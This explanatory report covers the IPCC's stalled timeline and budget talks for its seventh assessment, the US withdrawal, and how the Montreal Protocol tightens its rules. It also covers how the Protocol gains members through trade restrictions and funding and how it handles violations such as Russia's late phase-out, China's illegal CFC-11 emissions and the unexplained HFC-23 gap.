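*IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) reports that many developed countries, small island states and least developed countries want all three reports before the summit. The sixth assessment informed the first stocktake of progress, and these countries see little sense in completing the next one just before the latest evidence on impacts and emissions cuts arrives. Vanuatu argued in Lima that a delay would deprive countries of information they need for international negotiations. Antigua and Barbuda added that the proposed cycle of about six and a half years was as long as each of the previous two.

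Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya are among those that want more time. *IPCC'S AR7 TIMELINE IMPASSE PERSISTS OVER 'SCIENCE' VERSUS 'POLITICS' DIVIDE* (Bomzan, 2026), written for the Third World Network, a campaign group sympathetic to their case, gives the fullest account of it. India wants governments to review one report at a time, and not during UN climate meetings. A ministry with two climate specialists, for example, can't review a thousand-page draft while both are away at negotiations. India also wants authors to have a minimum period to consider comments. Kenya called a slower schedule a "great equaliser". These countries also say that a rushed assessment would miss research from developing countries, and that the IPCC shouldn't arrange its work around a political event.

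The panel's assessments take about seven years and stocktakes come every five, so aligning them once doesn't keep them aligned. In 2017 the panel considered shortening its cycle to five years, lengthening it to ten with an update halfway, or keeping it at seven and adding special reports for the stocktake. The group that studied these options did not agree on one.

The stocktake's schedule also supports India's position. Its technical phase, when experts review the evidence, ends in June 2028, and on all four timetables only Working Group I's report would be ready by then. The other two reports could still influence ministers in November, but they would come too late for the technical phase.

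Limited capacity is a weaker explanation for which countries oppose the schedule. Lindsey Fielder-Cook, who observed the Lima session for the Quaker UN Office, told Carbon Brief that the countries resisting the schedule had "serious and genuine concerns" about fairness in climate modelling. But she noted that small island states and many of the poorest countries, which have even less capacity, did not raise the same objections about time. She suspected that some governments were using these objections to hide their motives. Lisa Schipper, an author of the sixth assessment, called the refusal to set a deadline a tactic for reducing the influence of climate science. Neither can prove what governments intend, and a country such as Kenya may be objecting for the reasons it gives.

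### How consensus produces deadlock

Supporters of the 2028 schedule have also used the need for consensus to block proposals. In Bangkok, India asked to show its alternative timetable on the screen, but several countries that favoured the faster schedule declined to discuss India's proposal. The chair, Jim Skea, then proposed a task group to prepare a decision. Bomzan listed 23 countries that supported the draft and 30 that wanted no text at all. The session ended without a decision.

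The IPCC must do its best to reach consensus, but if it fails on a procedural question, it can vote under the rules of the World Meteorological Organization. Antigua and Barbuda describes the timetable as normally a procedural matter, while Saudi Arabia insists that it is a matter of substance, which governments must settle by consensus. In Bangkok, Saudi Arabia proposed requiring consensus for procedural decisions too, which the Netherlands opposed. A vote might settle the timetable, but the countries that lost could then delay the finished summaries, which need their approval line by line.

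Delegates disagree about how the minutes should record their disputes. Germany and France want the minutes to name the countries behind each position. Saudi Arabia objects to counting supporters, and India says the numbers don't matter when decisions require consensus. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that delegates at the Bangkok session therefore postponed approving the minutes of the previous three sessions.

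### The US withdrawal

On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered US agencies to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and the UN climate convention. *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (White House, 2026) lists the IPCC among the non-UN bodies, although two UN agencies founded it. The IPCC replied the next day that participation is voluntary and open to every member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization, "with or without a formal announcement". A country leaves the panel by no longer taking part, and can return by taking part again.

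In practice, the US government had left almost a year earlier. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the withdrawal reports that the government kept its delegation away from the February 2025 session in Hangzhou, the first the United States had missed since 1988. NASA ended its contract to support Working Group III, and the government nominated no authors for the seventh assessment. A group of US universities nominated 282 scientists instead, and the IPCC accepted 63 Americans as authors. The universities and several charities are raising money for their travel.

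The money is harder to replace. The United States has provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history, roughly $67 million. In 2024 it gave about $1.8 million, while Germany, the second-largest donor, gave $383,000. In 2025 the United States gave nothing. Other countries made up for a similar cut in 2017, but this time contributions have so far continued to fall. In the first half of 2025 the panel received 1.2 million Swiss francs and spent 2.9 million.

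The withdrawal also makes approval less effective. If the United States stays away from the approval sessions, it can't block any sentences, but it also won't have agreed to them. A later US government could still accept the science, but other governments couldn't hold it to the text on the grounds that its own delegates had negotiated it.

### A budget without a timetable

The timetable dispute spread to the budget because the cost of each year's work depends on when the reports are due. Governments agreed on neither the timetable nor the budget in Addis Ababa. Skea suspended the session on 16 October after it had overrun. *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal* (Varadhan, 2026) reports that many delegates from the poorest countries and small island states had already had to leave.

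The panel still had money in reserve, but without an approved budget its secretariat could not spend it in 2027. Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate, warned that this would severely curtail author meetings and everyday work. The session resumed online on 1 December, and early on 4 December governments agreed on a budget for 2027. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the online session describes the budget as partial, and Skea called it a "severe compromise". The IPCC's press release was more positive, but Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, called the release "misleading" because the work would continue only under very difficult conditions, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

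More than 30 African countries had warned the secretariat beforehand that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make an online session difficult. Fewer than ten managed to take part, a negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief. Absent countries can't object, so a decision can count as unanimous even when most African countries are missing.

Governments again postponed deciding on the timetable, this time until a session in Singapore in March 2027. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa session, Skea said in April 2026 that the reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments settled the dates before the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that wanted more time will probably get it, even though the panel never agreed to it.

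## How the Montreal Protocol changes its own rules

The members of the Montreal Protocol can quickly change binding limits on industry, unlike the IPCC's members, who have spent almost three years failing to agree on a timetable. They have done so at seven meetings since 1990, and each time the changes took legal effect within a year without any country having to ratify them. The treaty needed this procedure because its first version was far too weak to protect the ozone layer.

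### From a hypothesis to a treaty

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland hypothesized in *Nature* that CFCs are stable enough to drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. They proposed that the chlorine then destroys ozone in a chain reaction. UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer 2012* (2012) gives the two chemists' estimate that one chlorine atom could destroy as many as 100,000 ozone molecules.

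This remained a theory for more than ten years. In 1975 the US Environmental Protection Agency and the CFC industry each published a study of the costs and benefits of controls and reached opposite conclusions, according to TEAP (2007), a history by the treaty's own Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. Several countries banned CFCs in most spray cans in the late 1970s, but worldwide use kept growing.

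In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. Two months later, scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. CFCs were the main suspect, though some researchers blamed changes in the winds or in the sun's activity. The cause was still disputed when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. About two weeks later, strong evidence from aircraft flights over Antarctica that chlorine from CFCs was responsible became public.

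The industry's position had changed by then. CFC makers and users had opposed any controls without proof that CFCs damaged the ozone layer. In 1986 the chemical company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and the American industry group Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy came out in favour of global limits. UNEP considers this shift critically important.

Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed the protocol on the first day. The original 1987 controls were modest and took effect slowly. Industrialised countries had to hold their use of the five CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it by 20% from July 1993 and by 50% from July 1998. The freeze on halons began only in 1992. The parties could cancel the 50% cut by a two-thirds vote, provided the countries in favour accounted for at least two-thirds of consumption.

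### How the treaty counts chemicals

A tonne of one chemical can destroy much more ozone than a tonne of another, so the treaty gives each a weight, its ozone-depleting potential. CFC-11, a common CFC, has a weight of 1. For each group of chemicals, a country multiplies the tonnes of each by its weight and adds up the results:

Weighted total = (tonnes₁ × potential₁) + (tonnes₂ × potential₂) + …

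Suppose a country uses 100 tonnes of CFC-12, with an ozone-depleting potential of 1.0, and 50 tonnes of CFC-113, with a potential of 0.8. Its weighted total is 100 + 40 = 140 tonnes. A 50% cut leaves it 70 weighted tonnes, in any mix. It can give up CFC-113 and use 70 tonnes of CFC-12, or give up CFC-12 and use 87.5 tonnes of CFC-113. If its electronics firms can easily stop cleaning circuit boards with CFC-113, it can start there and leave its refrigerators until later.

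This freedom applies only within a group, and the negotiators put halons and CFCs in separate groups. Halon-1301 has a potential of 10, so if the two had shared a group, giving up one tonne of it would have allowed ten tonnes of CFC-12. The negotiators also signed the treaty before they had a figure for halon-2402, whose entry in the 1987 table reads "to be determined". The figure is now 6.

The limits apply to both production and consumption, and consumption has an unusual definition:

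Consumption = production + imports − exports

A country that makes 100 weighted tonnes, imports 20 and exports 50 counts as consuming 70. A limit on production alone would not have bound countries that import all their CFCs, and a limit on consumption alone would have let producers make as much as they liked for export.

Consumption in this sense measures supply rather than use. CFCs count as soon as someone makes or imports them, even if they then sit in a warehouse for ten years. CFCs inside imported refrigerators don't count, because the definition excludes chemicals in finished products. These results are odd, but officials can check factory records and customs forms much more easily than they can measure leaks from millions of refrigerators.

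The treaty lets each government choose how to make its cuts, such as by taxing the chemicals, banning particular uses or issuing quotas. Countries can also transfer part of their production allowances to one another, as long as their combined production stays within the limit.

### Adjustments and amendments

The 1987 text required the parties to review the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that. At least a year before each review, the parties have to appoint panels of experts, which report within a year. The parties then decide what to change. They have met every year since 1989, most recently in November 2026.

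An adjustment changes the limits, deadlines or weights for chemicals that the treaty already controls. Governments must receive a proposal at least six months before the meeting and must try to reach consensus on it. If they can't, the current text, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), allows a vote. To pass, the proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the countries voting, including more than half of the developing countries and more than half of the industrialised ones.

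If 110 developing and 40 industrialised countries vote, for example, a proposal backed by 105 developing and 15 industrialised countries fails. It has 80% of the votes overall, but fewer than half of the industrialised countries support it.

An adjustment normally binds every party six months after the UN sends out formal notice, including any that voted against it. Parties cannot opt out of individual rules, so a government that finds a new limit unacceptable can only leave the whole treaty, with a year's notice.

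Under the original 1987 rule, an adjustment needed the support of two-thirds of the parties, and these had to account for at least half of world consumption, so a few large users could together block any change. The parties replaced this test with the double majority in 1990. According to UNEP, they had never held a vote by 2012 because they had reached consensus every time. The rule may have helped produce that consensus, since a government that knows it can be outvoted has a reason to bargain that governments approving an IPCC summary do not have.

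Adding a new chemical or institution takes an amendment. Under *Article 9* of the Vienna Convention, as published by the Ozone Secretariat, two-thirds of the parties voting can adopt an amendment, but it binds only the countries that ratify it.

The London meeting of 1990 produced both adjustments and an amendment on the same day, 29 June. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) records that the adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991, just over eight months later. The amendment took effect in 1992, and only for countries that had ratified it. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Ozone Timeline*, it took until 2014 for every party to ratify the first four amendments. The parties had already asked in London for a review of ways to speed up the amendment procedure, as the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision II/16* shows,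 but amendments still need ratification.

### From London to Kigali

The table lists the main changes at each meeting. The phase-out dates are for industrialised countries.

| Meeting | Adjustment | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | End CFCs and halons by 2000 | Adds more CFCs and two solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform; creates a fund for developing countries |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End halons by 1994 and CFCs by 1996 | Adds hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which are milder substitutes for CFCs, and the pesticide methyl bromide |
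| Vienna, 1995 | Lower limit on HCFCs; end date for methyl bromide | None |
| Montreal, 1997 | Earlier end date for methyl bromide | Requires licences for imports and exports |
| Beijing, 1999 | Limits on what industrialised countries make for developing ones | Adds bromochloromethane |
| Montreal, 2007 | Earlier end to HCFCs | None |
| Kigali, 2016 | None | Adds hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) |
| Quito, 2018 | Small exemptions for HCFCs | None |

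The parties went from a freeze on halons to a complete phase-out in five years. They agreed in November 1992 to end halon production by January 1994, and the decision became binding only about three months before the deadline. An amendment could hardly have taken effect that fast.

Some adjustments are tiny. In 1995 the parties replaced the words "three point one" with "two point eight" in the article on HCFCs, as the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* shows. The treaty limits a country's HCFC consumption to its 1989 HCFC consumption plus this percentage of its 1989 CFC consumption. For a country that consumed 10,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs and 100 of HCFCs in 1989, the change lowered the limit from 410 tonnes to 380.

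Adjustments can also loosen the rules. The one agreed in Quito lets countries keep small amounts of HCFCs for a few special purposes, such as medical sprays for burns.

### Judging which substitutes were ready

Three expert panels now serve the treaty. The Scientific Assessment Panel studies the atmosphere, the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies harm to health and nature, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel studies substitutes and their costs. Hundreds of scientists work on each scientific assessment, and the full 2026 edition is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

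Governments don't edit the panels' reports. An intergovernmental body supervised the first assessment in 1989, but it played little part in the drafting, and governments never appointed another such body. They keep control by nominating the technology panel's members, appointing them for up to four years at a time and deciding which questions to ask.

Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, set up the panels without the parties' authorisation and asked for it eight months later. He allowed the technology panel to recruit engineers and managers from industry, who knew which substitutes companies were testing, often long before the results appeared in journals.

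The panel works through committees for particular industries. In 1990, for example, the parties asked it how soon users could give up methyl chloroform and what that would cost. They also asked which applications would need HCFCs as a temporary substitute, and how the alternatives compared on toxicity, fire risk and energy use. A chemical that spares the ozone layer can still be too flammable for a home refrigerator.

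The first assessment concluded in 1989 that it was technically feasible to cut the five CFCs by at least 95% by 2000. A year later in London, the parties agreed to end them altogether by that date. They could grant exemptions for uses without a good substitute, such as asthma inhalers. Even the industry experts had been cautious about how quickly CFCs could be cut, at least in rich countries, which had to stop by 1996.

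An expert from industry may have reasons to mislead the panel. A CFC producer gains if the panel decides that no substitute works, and a company selling a substitute gains if the panel decides that its product does. In 1989 and 1990 the panel excluded CFC producers. It admitted them once they supported further cuts and were developing alternatives. The parties never again excluded the makers of a newly controlled chemical, even though some producers of methyl chloroform and methyl bromide opposed the treaty.

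The Ozone Secretariat's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer* describes the panel's present safeguards. Members serve as individuals and may not take instructions from a government or company. They must disclose their interests, and they write by consensus but must report minority views. The panel may present technical options, but it may not recommend policies or judge national plans. It is less open than the IPCC because it admits no observers and keeps its drafts confidential. That may help engineers speak freely, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has influenced the result. Most of the evidence that the system worked comes from people who took part in it.

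### The Kigali Amendment

The treaty helped create the problem that the Kigali Amendment addresses. Companies replaced CFCs with HCFCs, and when the parties restricted those too, many switched to HFCs, which warm the climate.

The parties could not control HFCs by adjustment, because the treaty did not list them. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed an amendment in 2009. Some governments objected that HFCs belonged under the UN climate convention, and the parties took six years just to agree to work towards an amendment. They adopted one in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016.

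The old formula would have counted any amount of HFCs as zero, because they all have an ozone-depleting potential of zero. The amendment instead uses global warming potential, which compares the warming from a tonne of gas over 100 years with the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide. A tonne of HFC-134a, a common refrigerant, counts as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a tonne of HFC-32 counts as 675. A country that replaces 100 tonnes of HFC-134a with 100 tonnes of HFC-32 cuts its weighted consumption of these gases by more than half, from 143,000 tonnes to 67,500.

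The cuts stop short of zero. Most industrialised countries had to cut to 90% of their starting level from 2019 and 60% from 2024, and they must reach 15% in 2036. Most developing countries began with a freeze in 2024 and must reach 20% by 2045. A smaller group that includes India and several Gulf states starts with a freeze in 2028 and must reach 15% by 2047.

Developing countries' starting levels depend partly on how much HFC they used in 2020 to 2022, or in 2024 to 2026 for the later group. The parties adopted the amendment before any of those years, so a country could get a larger allowance by using more. The 1987 treaty had the same weakness, since developing countries' starting levels could be based on their 1995 to 1997 average, but it capped those levels at 0.3 kilograms per person.

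The amendment took effect on 1 January 2019. The parties had set its threshold at 20 ratifications, whereas the Vienna Convention's standard rule would have required two-thirds of the parties, more than 130 countries. Ratifications passed 100 only in 2020, so the standard rule would have delayed the controls by more than a year. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025), 169 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment by November 2025.

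Now that HFCs are on the list, the parties can tighten the limits on them by adjustment. An adjustment would bind every country that has ratified the Kigali Amendment, but not the others, because they have no HFC limits to adjust.

### Design or luck

It is unclear whether the negotiators meant to start with weak controls and tighten them later, and the treaty's official histories differ. TEAP writes that governments knew in 1987 that the controls were probably inadequate and included regular reviews for that reason. UNEP recalls that many people believed the original agreement had solved the problem, and doubts that many negotiators foresaw how often the parties would use adjustments.

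The 1987 text partly supports the idea of a plan. Its preamble gives the elimination of these chemicals as the ultimate objective, and it already provides for reviews and adjustments. But it also includes a clause for cancelling the 50% cut, which a government certain of having to tighten the controls would have had little reason to want. The negotiators seem to have been prepared to tighten or loosen the controls, depending on what they learned.

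Almost all the new information at the time supported tighter controls. Scientists confirmed that chlorine was causing the ozone hole. The 1989 assessment found that even if every country obeyed the original treaty, the amount of chlorine in the atmosphere would at least double over the next century. Substitutes were also easier to find than governments had expected. In 1987 halons seemed so essential for fighting fires that negotiators could not agree on any cut. If the replacements had been poisonous or very expensive, the parties could have used the same procedure to postpone the cuts.

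The negotiators deserve credit for making the treaty easy to change in response to new evidence, but they could not have known that the evidence would make agreement easier. Starting with a weak treaty also allowed more damage, because CFCs stay in the air for decades and every year of high production added to the harm. A stricter treaty might have prevented some of it if enough countries had signed.

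Progress was slower where substitutes were harder to find. The parties first controlled methyl bromide in 1992, but twenty years later UNEP still expected the last stage of its phase-out to be difficult. The parties can also receive a clear warning from their panels and do little about it. At the parties' meeting in November 2026, the experts again reported a gap between countries' reported emissions of HFC-23, an especially strong greenhouse gas, and the emissions implied by air measurements. The Ozone Secretariat reports that the parties asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily. The parties could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in the regions with the fewest.

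## How the Montreal Protocol won members and deals with cheating

An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol binds every member, but countries can choose not to join. In the late 1980s, staying out was attractive because CFCs were cheap and useful, and the ozone layer shields people even if their governments do nothing to protect it. India was planning to make and use more CFCs and at first resisted joining, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. If enough large countries had done the same, their growing emissions could have cancelled out everyone else's cuts.

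### Why a country might stay out

In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, the economist Scott Barrett (2000) treats ozone protection as a prisoners' dilemma, in which each player does best by not cooperating, but all do better if everyone cooperates than if no one does.

Suppose the world has ten identical countries. Giving up CFCs costs a country 5 and brings a benefit of 2 to each of the ten, itself included. If all ten give them up, each gains 20 and pays 5, for a net gain of 15. But a country that stays out while the other nine act gains 18 and pays nothing. Whatever the others do, joining costs a country 5 and adds only 2 to its own benefits, so it saves 3 by staying out. All ten countries reason the same way, so none of them joins and each gains 0 instead of 15.

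Within a country, a court can enforce a contract that gets people out of such a trap, but no court or police force can make governments keep a treaty. Barrett therefore argues that a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning its own terms must make joining and complying worthwhile.

### Trade restrictions and the tipping point

The 1987 text required members to stop importing CFCs and halons from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members when calculating their consumption. A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 50 to non-members therefore counted as consuming 100 tonnes instead of 50. Members also agreed to ban imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. They considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113, but experts advised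 that this was not feasible.

Suppose these restrictions cost a non-member 0.5 in lost trade for each member. The table shows what one of the ten countries ends up with.

| Other countries that have joined | If it joins | If it stays out, without trade restrictions | If it stays out, with trade restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| 7 | 11 | 14 | 10.5 |
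| 9 | 15 | 18 | 13.5 |

Joining still leaves a country a net 3 worse off, but staying out now leaves it 0.5 × n worse off, where n is the number of other members. A country therefore gains by joining when 0.5 × n is greater than 3, which means more than six others have joined. Once seven have joined, the eighth gains by following, which increases the loss from staying out for the ninth and tenth, and eventually every country can join. Below the threshold, membership shrinks because members do better by leaving, as each would if there were only three.

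Barrett compares this to a coordination game, in which each player wants to do what most of the others do, as when drivers choose which side of the road to use. The restrictions therefore do little to attract the first few members. The negotiators dealt with this partly by delaying the treaty's start until at least eleven countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. A government could then ratify early without the risk of making cuts almost alone.

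A trade ban also hurts the countries that impose it, so non-members might have doubted that members would impose one. In *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, Barrett (2009) thinks the threat was believable because members feared that CFC production would otherwise move to countries outside the treaty and that they would end up importing the goods. Restricting trade protected members' own industries as well as the ozone layer.

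According to Barrett, members never had to carry out the threat because every country eventually joined. The threat may be why they joined, but they could also have had other reasons. Barrett writes that the starting conditions were unusually favourable, since ozone loss harms every country and replacing the chemicals was fairly cheap.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, also warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy in a climate treaty. A customs officer can check whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but two identical products from the same country may have very different carbon footprints, depending on where their makers got the electricity.

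### The United States would have gained by acting alone

In the example, every country's own benefit is smaller than its cost. Official estimates showed the opposite for the United States, which made and used about a third of the world's CFCs. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that carrying out the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion in 1985 dollars. It estimated the American benefits at about $1.4 trillion if the United States made the cuts alone and $3.6 trillion if other countries made them too. Most of the benefits came from preventing skin cancer deaths.

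These estimates depend on the value the agency placed on a life and on benefits extending far into the future. But acting alone would still have been worthwhile unless the agency had overstated the benefits by a factor of about 65 or more. The 1988 analysis can't explain why the United States signed in 1987, but the president's Council of Economic Advisers had reached a similar conclusion during the negotiations.

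Countries like this can set off the tipping process. If seven of the ten countries in the example had an own benefit above 5, they would join regardless of what the others did, and the trade restrictions would then bring in the remaining three. The United States still had good reason to want a treaty, because other countries' cuts more than doubled its estimated benefits.

### Time and money for developing countries

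During its ten-year grace period, a developing country could increase its use of CFCs, as long as that use stayed below 0.3 kilograms per person. It then had to meet the same final limits as rich countries. Barrett considers this an important difference from the Kyoto Protocol, which set no emission limits for developing countries.

China and India wanted more than extra time to comply. Indian officials worried that their industry would come to depend on technology owned by foreign companies, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024). In London in 1990, governments created the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

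The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", the extra costs a developing country bears because of the treaty. If a refrigerator factory needs new equipment to use a different gas, the fund can pay for it, but not for an expansion the owner wanted anyway. Rich countries contribute according to the scale the UN uses to divide the cost of its own budget among members. An executive committee of seven developing and seven industrialised countries approves the projects. Its decisions need a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can control the money alone. By November 2023, contributions had reached $5 billion.

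In the example, a country gains by joining only if more than six others are members. A payment of 2 towards the cost of joining lowers that threshold to more than two. If the fund pays the whole cost of 5, a country gains by joining even if nobody else has. But each rich country would prefer the others to provide the money. Barrett (2000) calls this ratcheting up the cooperation problem. The rich countries first had to agree to cut their own emissions, and then to pay for other countries' cuts as well.

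The fund covered developing countries' costs, so joining left them no worse off, while the trade restrictions made them worse off if they stayed out. Barrett argues that the payments also made the threat of restrictions fairer, and that the threat was legitimate because every member had a say in the rules. Countries that had not yet joined had less of a say, though several of them took part in the London talks that created the fund.

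Members are using the same combination for HFCs, the warming gases that replaced CFCs. According to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment by November 2026, and the five African countries that had not were Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Libya and Sudan. From 2033, members must stop trading HFCs with countries that have not ratified.

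### Did industry follow regulation or profit from it?

DuPont's support for global limits in 1986 helped the negotiators, and historians disagree about why the company gave it. One explanation is profit. By the 1980s many companies made the common CFCs and sold them cheaply. The substitutes were harder to make and cost several times as much, so a worldwide limit would replace a crowded market with a more profitable one. European producers suspected at the time that the Americans already had substitutes waiting. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe made a careful version of the profit argument in 1997, presenting DuPont's position as a strategy to gain an advantage from regulation.

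DuPont's earlier behaviour is hard to reconcile with a long-standing plan. It scaled back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when the threat of new American rules faded, and expanded it again in 1986, when the threat returned. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the US government to force it to regulate, and American companies preferred limits that also applied to their foreign competitors. In his 2003 history of the treaty, Edward Parson rejected the claim that industry supported controls because it already had substitutes.

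DuPont also resisted a complete ban after the treaty was signed. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told three US senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Eleven days later a scientific panel led by NASA reported that ozone was declining over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica. On 24 March DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs.

This sequence suggests that regulation and science moved the company first, and that the prospect of profit then made it easier for the company to agree. Barrett notes that CFC makers were best placed to make the replacements, and that the treaty opened new markets for them while closing the old ones. They still lost some customers. Many electronics firms, for example, learned to clean circuit boards with water or to avoid cleaning them at all.

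### What happens when a member breaks the rules

A country that joined to avoid the trade restrictions may still be tempted to cheat. The non-compliance procedure, which governments adopted in Copenhagen in 1992, starts with the production and trade figures each country reports every year. If the figures show a breach, a committee of ten governments asks the country for an explanation and tries to agree on a plan with deadlines for correcting it. Countries can also report themselves, and many do, because they may then receive help.

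The committee sends its recommendations to the annual meeting of all the parties, which can offer assistance, issue a caution or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty. Suspension can cut off trade in the controlled chemicals, so the penalty for cheating resembles the penalty for staying out. In most cases the committee relies on publicly naming the country and helping it comply. The committee has no inspectors, but the Stimson Center says that agencies carrying out the fund's projects, such as the World Bank, provide some confirmation of the data.

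The first serious test came in 1995, when Russia and several other countries in eastern Europe warned that they would miss the January 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. The Soviet Union had joined as an industrialised country, so Russia had no grace period and no right to money from the Multilateral Fund, even though its economy had collapsed. Russian factories were also a likely source of CFCs for smugglers, who could sell them at a high price in countries where production had stopped.

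The parties met in Vienna that December. Over Russia's objections, they asked it for a detailed phase-out plan and restricted its CFC exports, except to some of its former Soviet neighbours. They supported international aid for Russia on the condition that it reported its progress. The Global Environment Facility (a separate international fund) and a group of donor governments helped pay to close the factories, and production ended in December 2000, almost five years late.

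Russia got more time and money than a strict reading of the treaty allowed. A harsher response might have driven it out of the treaty while its factories kept running, and a softer one would have shown other countries that they could miss deadlines with little consequence. Donors could withhold the aid if the plan slipped, which gave Russia a reason to keep to it.

In November 2025, the parties suspended North Korea's trading rights, barring trade in HCFCs between it and all other members. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) describes this as the first suspension of its kind. At the same meeting, the parties could not agree on the membership of the compliance committee because of a dispute over the seat for eastern Europe. They settled the membership by consensus at an extraordinary meeting in July 2026, narrowly avoiding the first vote in the treaty's history.

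### The return of CFC-11

The reporting system cannot detect a breach when a government doesn't know what its own factories are doing. In 2018 scientists found a large breach by measuring the air.

CFC-11 stays in the air for about 52 years on average, so roughly 2% of it breaks down each year. Scientists can work out emissions from the amount in the air and how quickly it changes:

Emissions = yearly change in the amount in the air + (amount in the air ÷ average lifetime)

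In the 2010s the air held about 5.6 million tonnes of CFC-11, of which around 108,000 tonnes broke down each year. If the total fell by only 54,000 tonnes in a year, people must have released another 54,000 tonnes, mostly through leaks from old refrigerators and insulating foam. If the fall slowed to 41,000 tonnes, emissions must have risen to 67,000.

Stephen Montzka of the US atmospheric agency NOAA and colleagues reported a change of about this size in *Nature* in May 2018. Emissions had risen by some 13,000 tonnes a year after 2012, although countries reported almost no production and the worldwide ban had applied since 2010. The extra gas seemed too much to come from old equipment. Other pollutants in the same air suggested that it came from eastern Asia.

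In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a British campaign group, published evidence that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces were using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. (The Stimson Center misdates the findings to 2022.) Manufacturers told EIA's investigators that CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal alternative and made better foam.

A second team, led by Matthew Rigby, then looked for the source of the gas. Stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma had recorded bursts of CFC-11 when the wind blew from certain directions, and the team used weather models to trace that air back. In 2019 the team reported that emissions from eastern China, mainly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012. That increase accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise.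 The team could not locate the rest because too few stations were close enough to other possible sources.

The Chinese government inspected foam makers, closed illegal factories and prosecuted some of the people responsible. Two studies published in *Nature* in 2021 reported that global CFC-11 emissions had returned to about their earlier level by 2019. The ozone layer probably suffered little lasting harm, though foam made during those years will keep leaking CFC-11 for decades.

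Cheating on this scale continued for about five years before anyone outside the industry published evidence of it. That evidence came from scientists and campaigners, not from the reports that governments file under the treaty. Publicity and domestic enforcement then ended most of the illegal production fairly quickly. This worked partly because the Chinese government chose to act, and partly because two monitoring stations happened to be downwind of the emissions.

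### HFC-23 and the Kigali meeting of 2026

The parties now face a similar puzzle with HFC-23, a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. The Kigali Amendment requires factories to destroy it as far as practicable. In November 2025, expert panels told the parties that emissions estimated from atmospheric measurements exceeded those they could account for by 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes a year, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). Under the treaty, a tonne of HFC-23 counts as 14,800 tonnes of CO₂, so the gap equals about 140 to 200 million tonnes of CO₂ a year.

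The experts found no new industry or other source that could explain the gap. They noted that it had been wide since 2015, when a market for carbon credits from destroying HFC-23 ended. Factories in developing countries had earned these credits under the Kyoto Protocol. Without them, a factory must pay to destroy the gas but can release it for free, which gives its owner a motive to cheat. The experts called any link to the gap speculative, however. Barrett (2009) cites evidence that the credits had also encouraged companies to produce more HFCs.

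In Kigali in November 2026, the parties asked for analysis and voluntary data, but these may not be enough to explain the gap. As with CFC-11, finding the source will probably take measurements close to the factories.

The parties had more success with money. The Ozone Secretariat reports that they agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029, with $360 million in new contributions and $335 million left over from earlier years. The treaty's technology panel had estimated the need at $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's report on the funding talks, *Rwanda* (2026), so the package covers 41% to 57% of the estimate. The previous package, for 2024 to 2026, was almost $1 billion.

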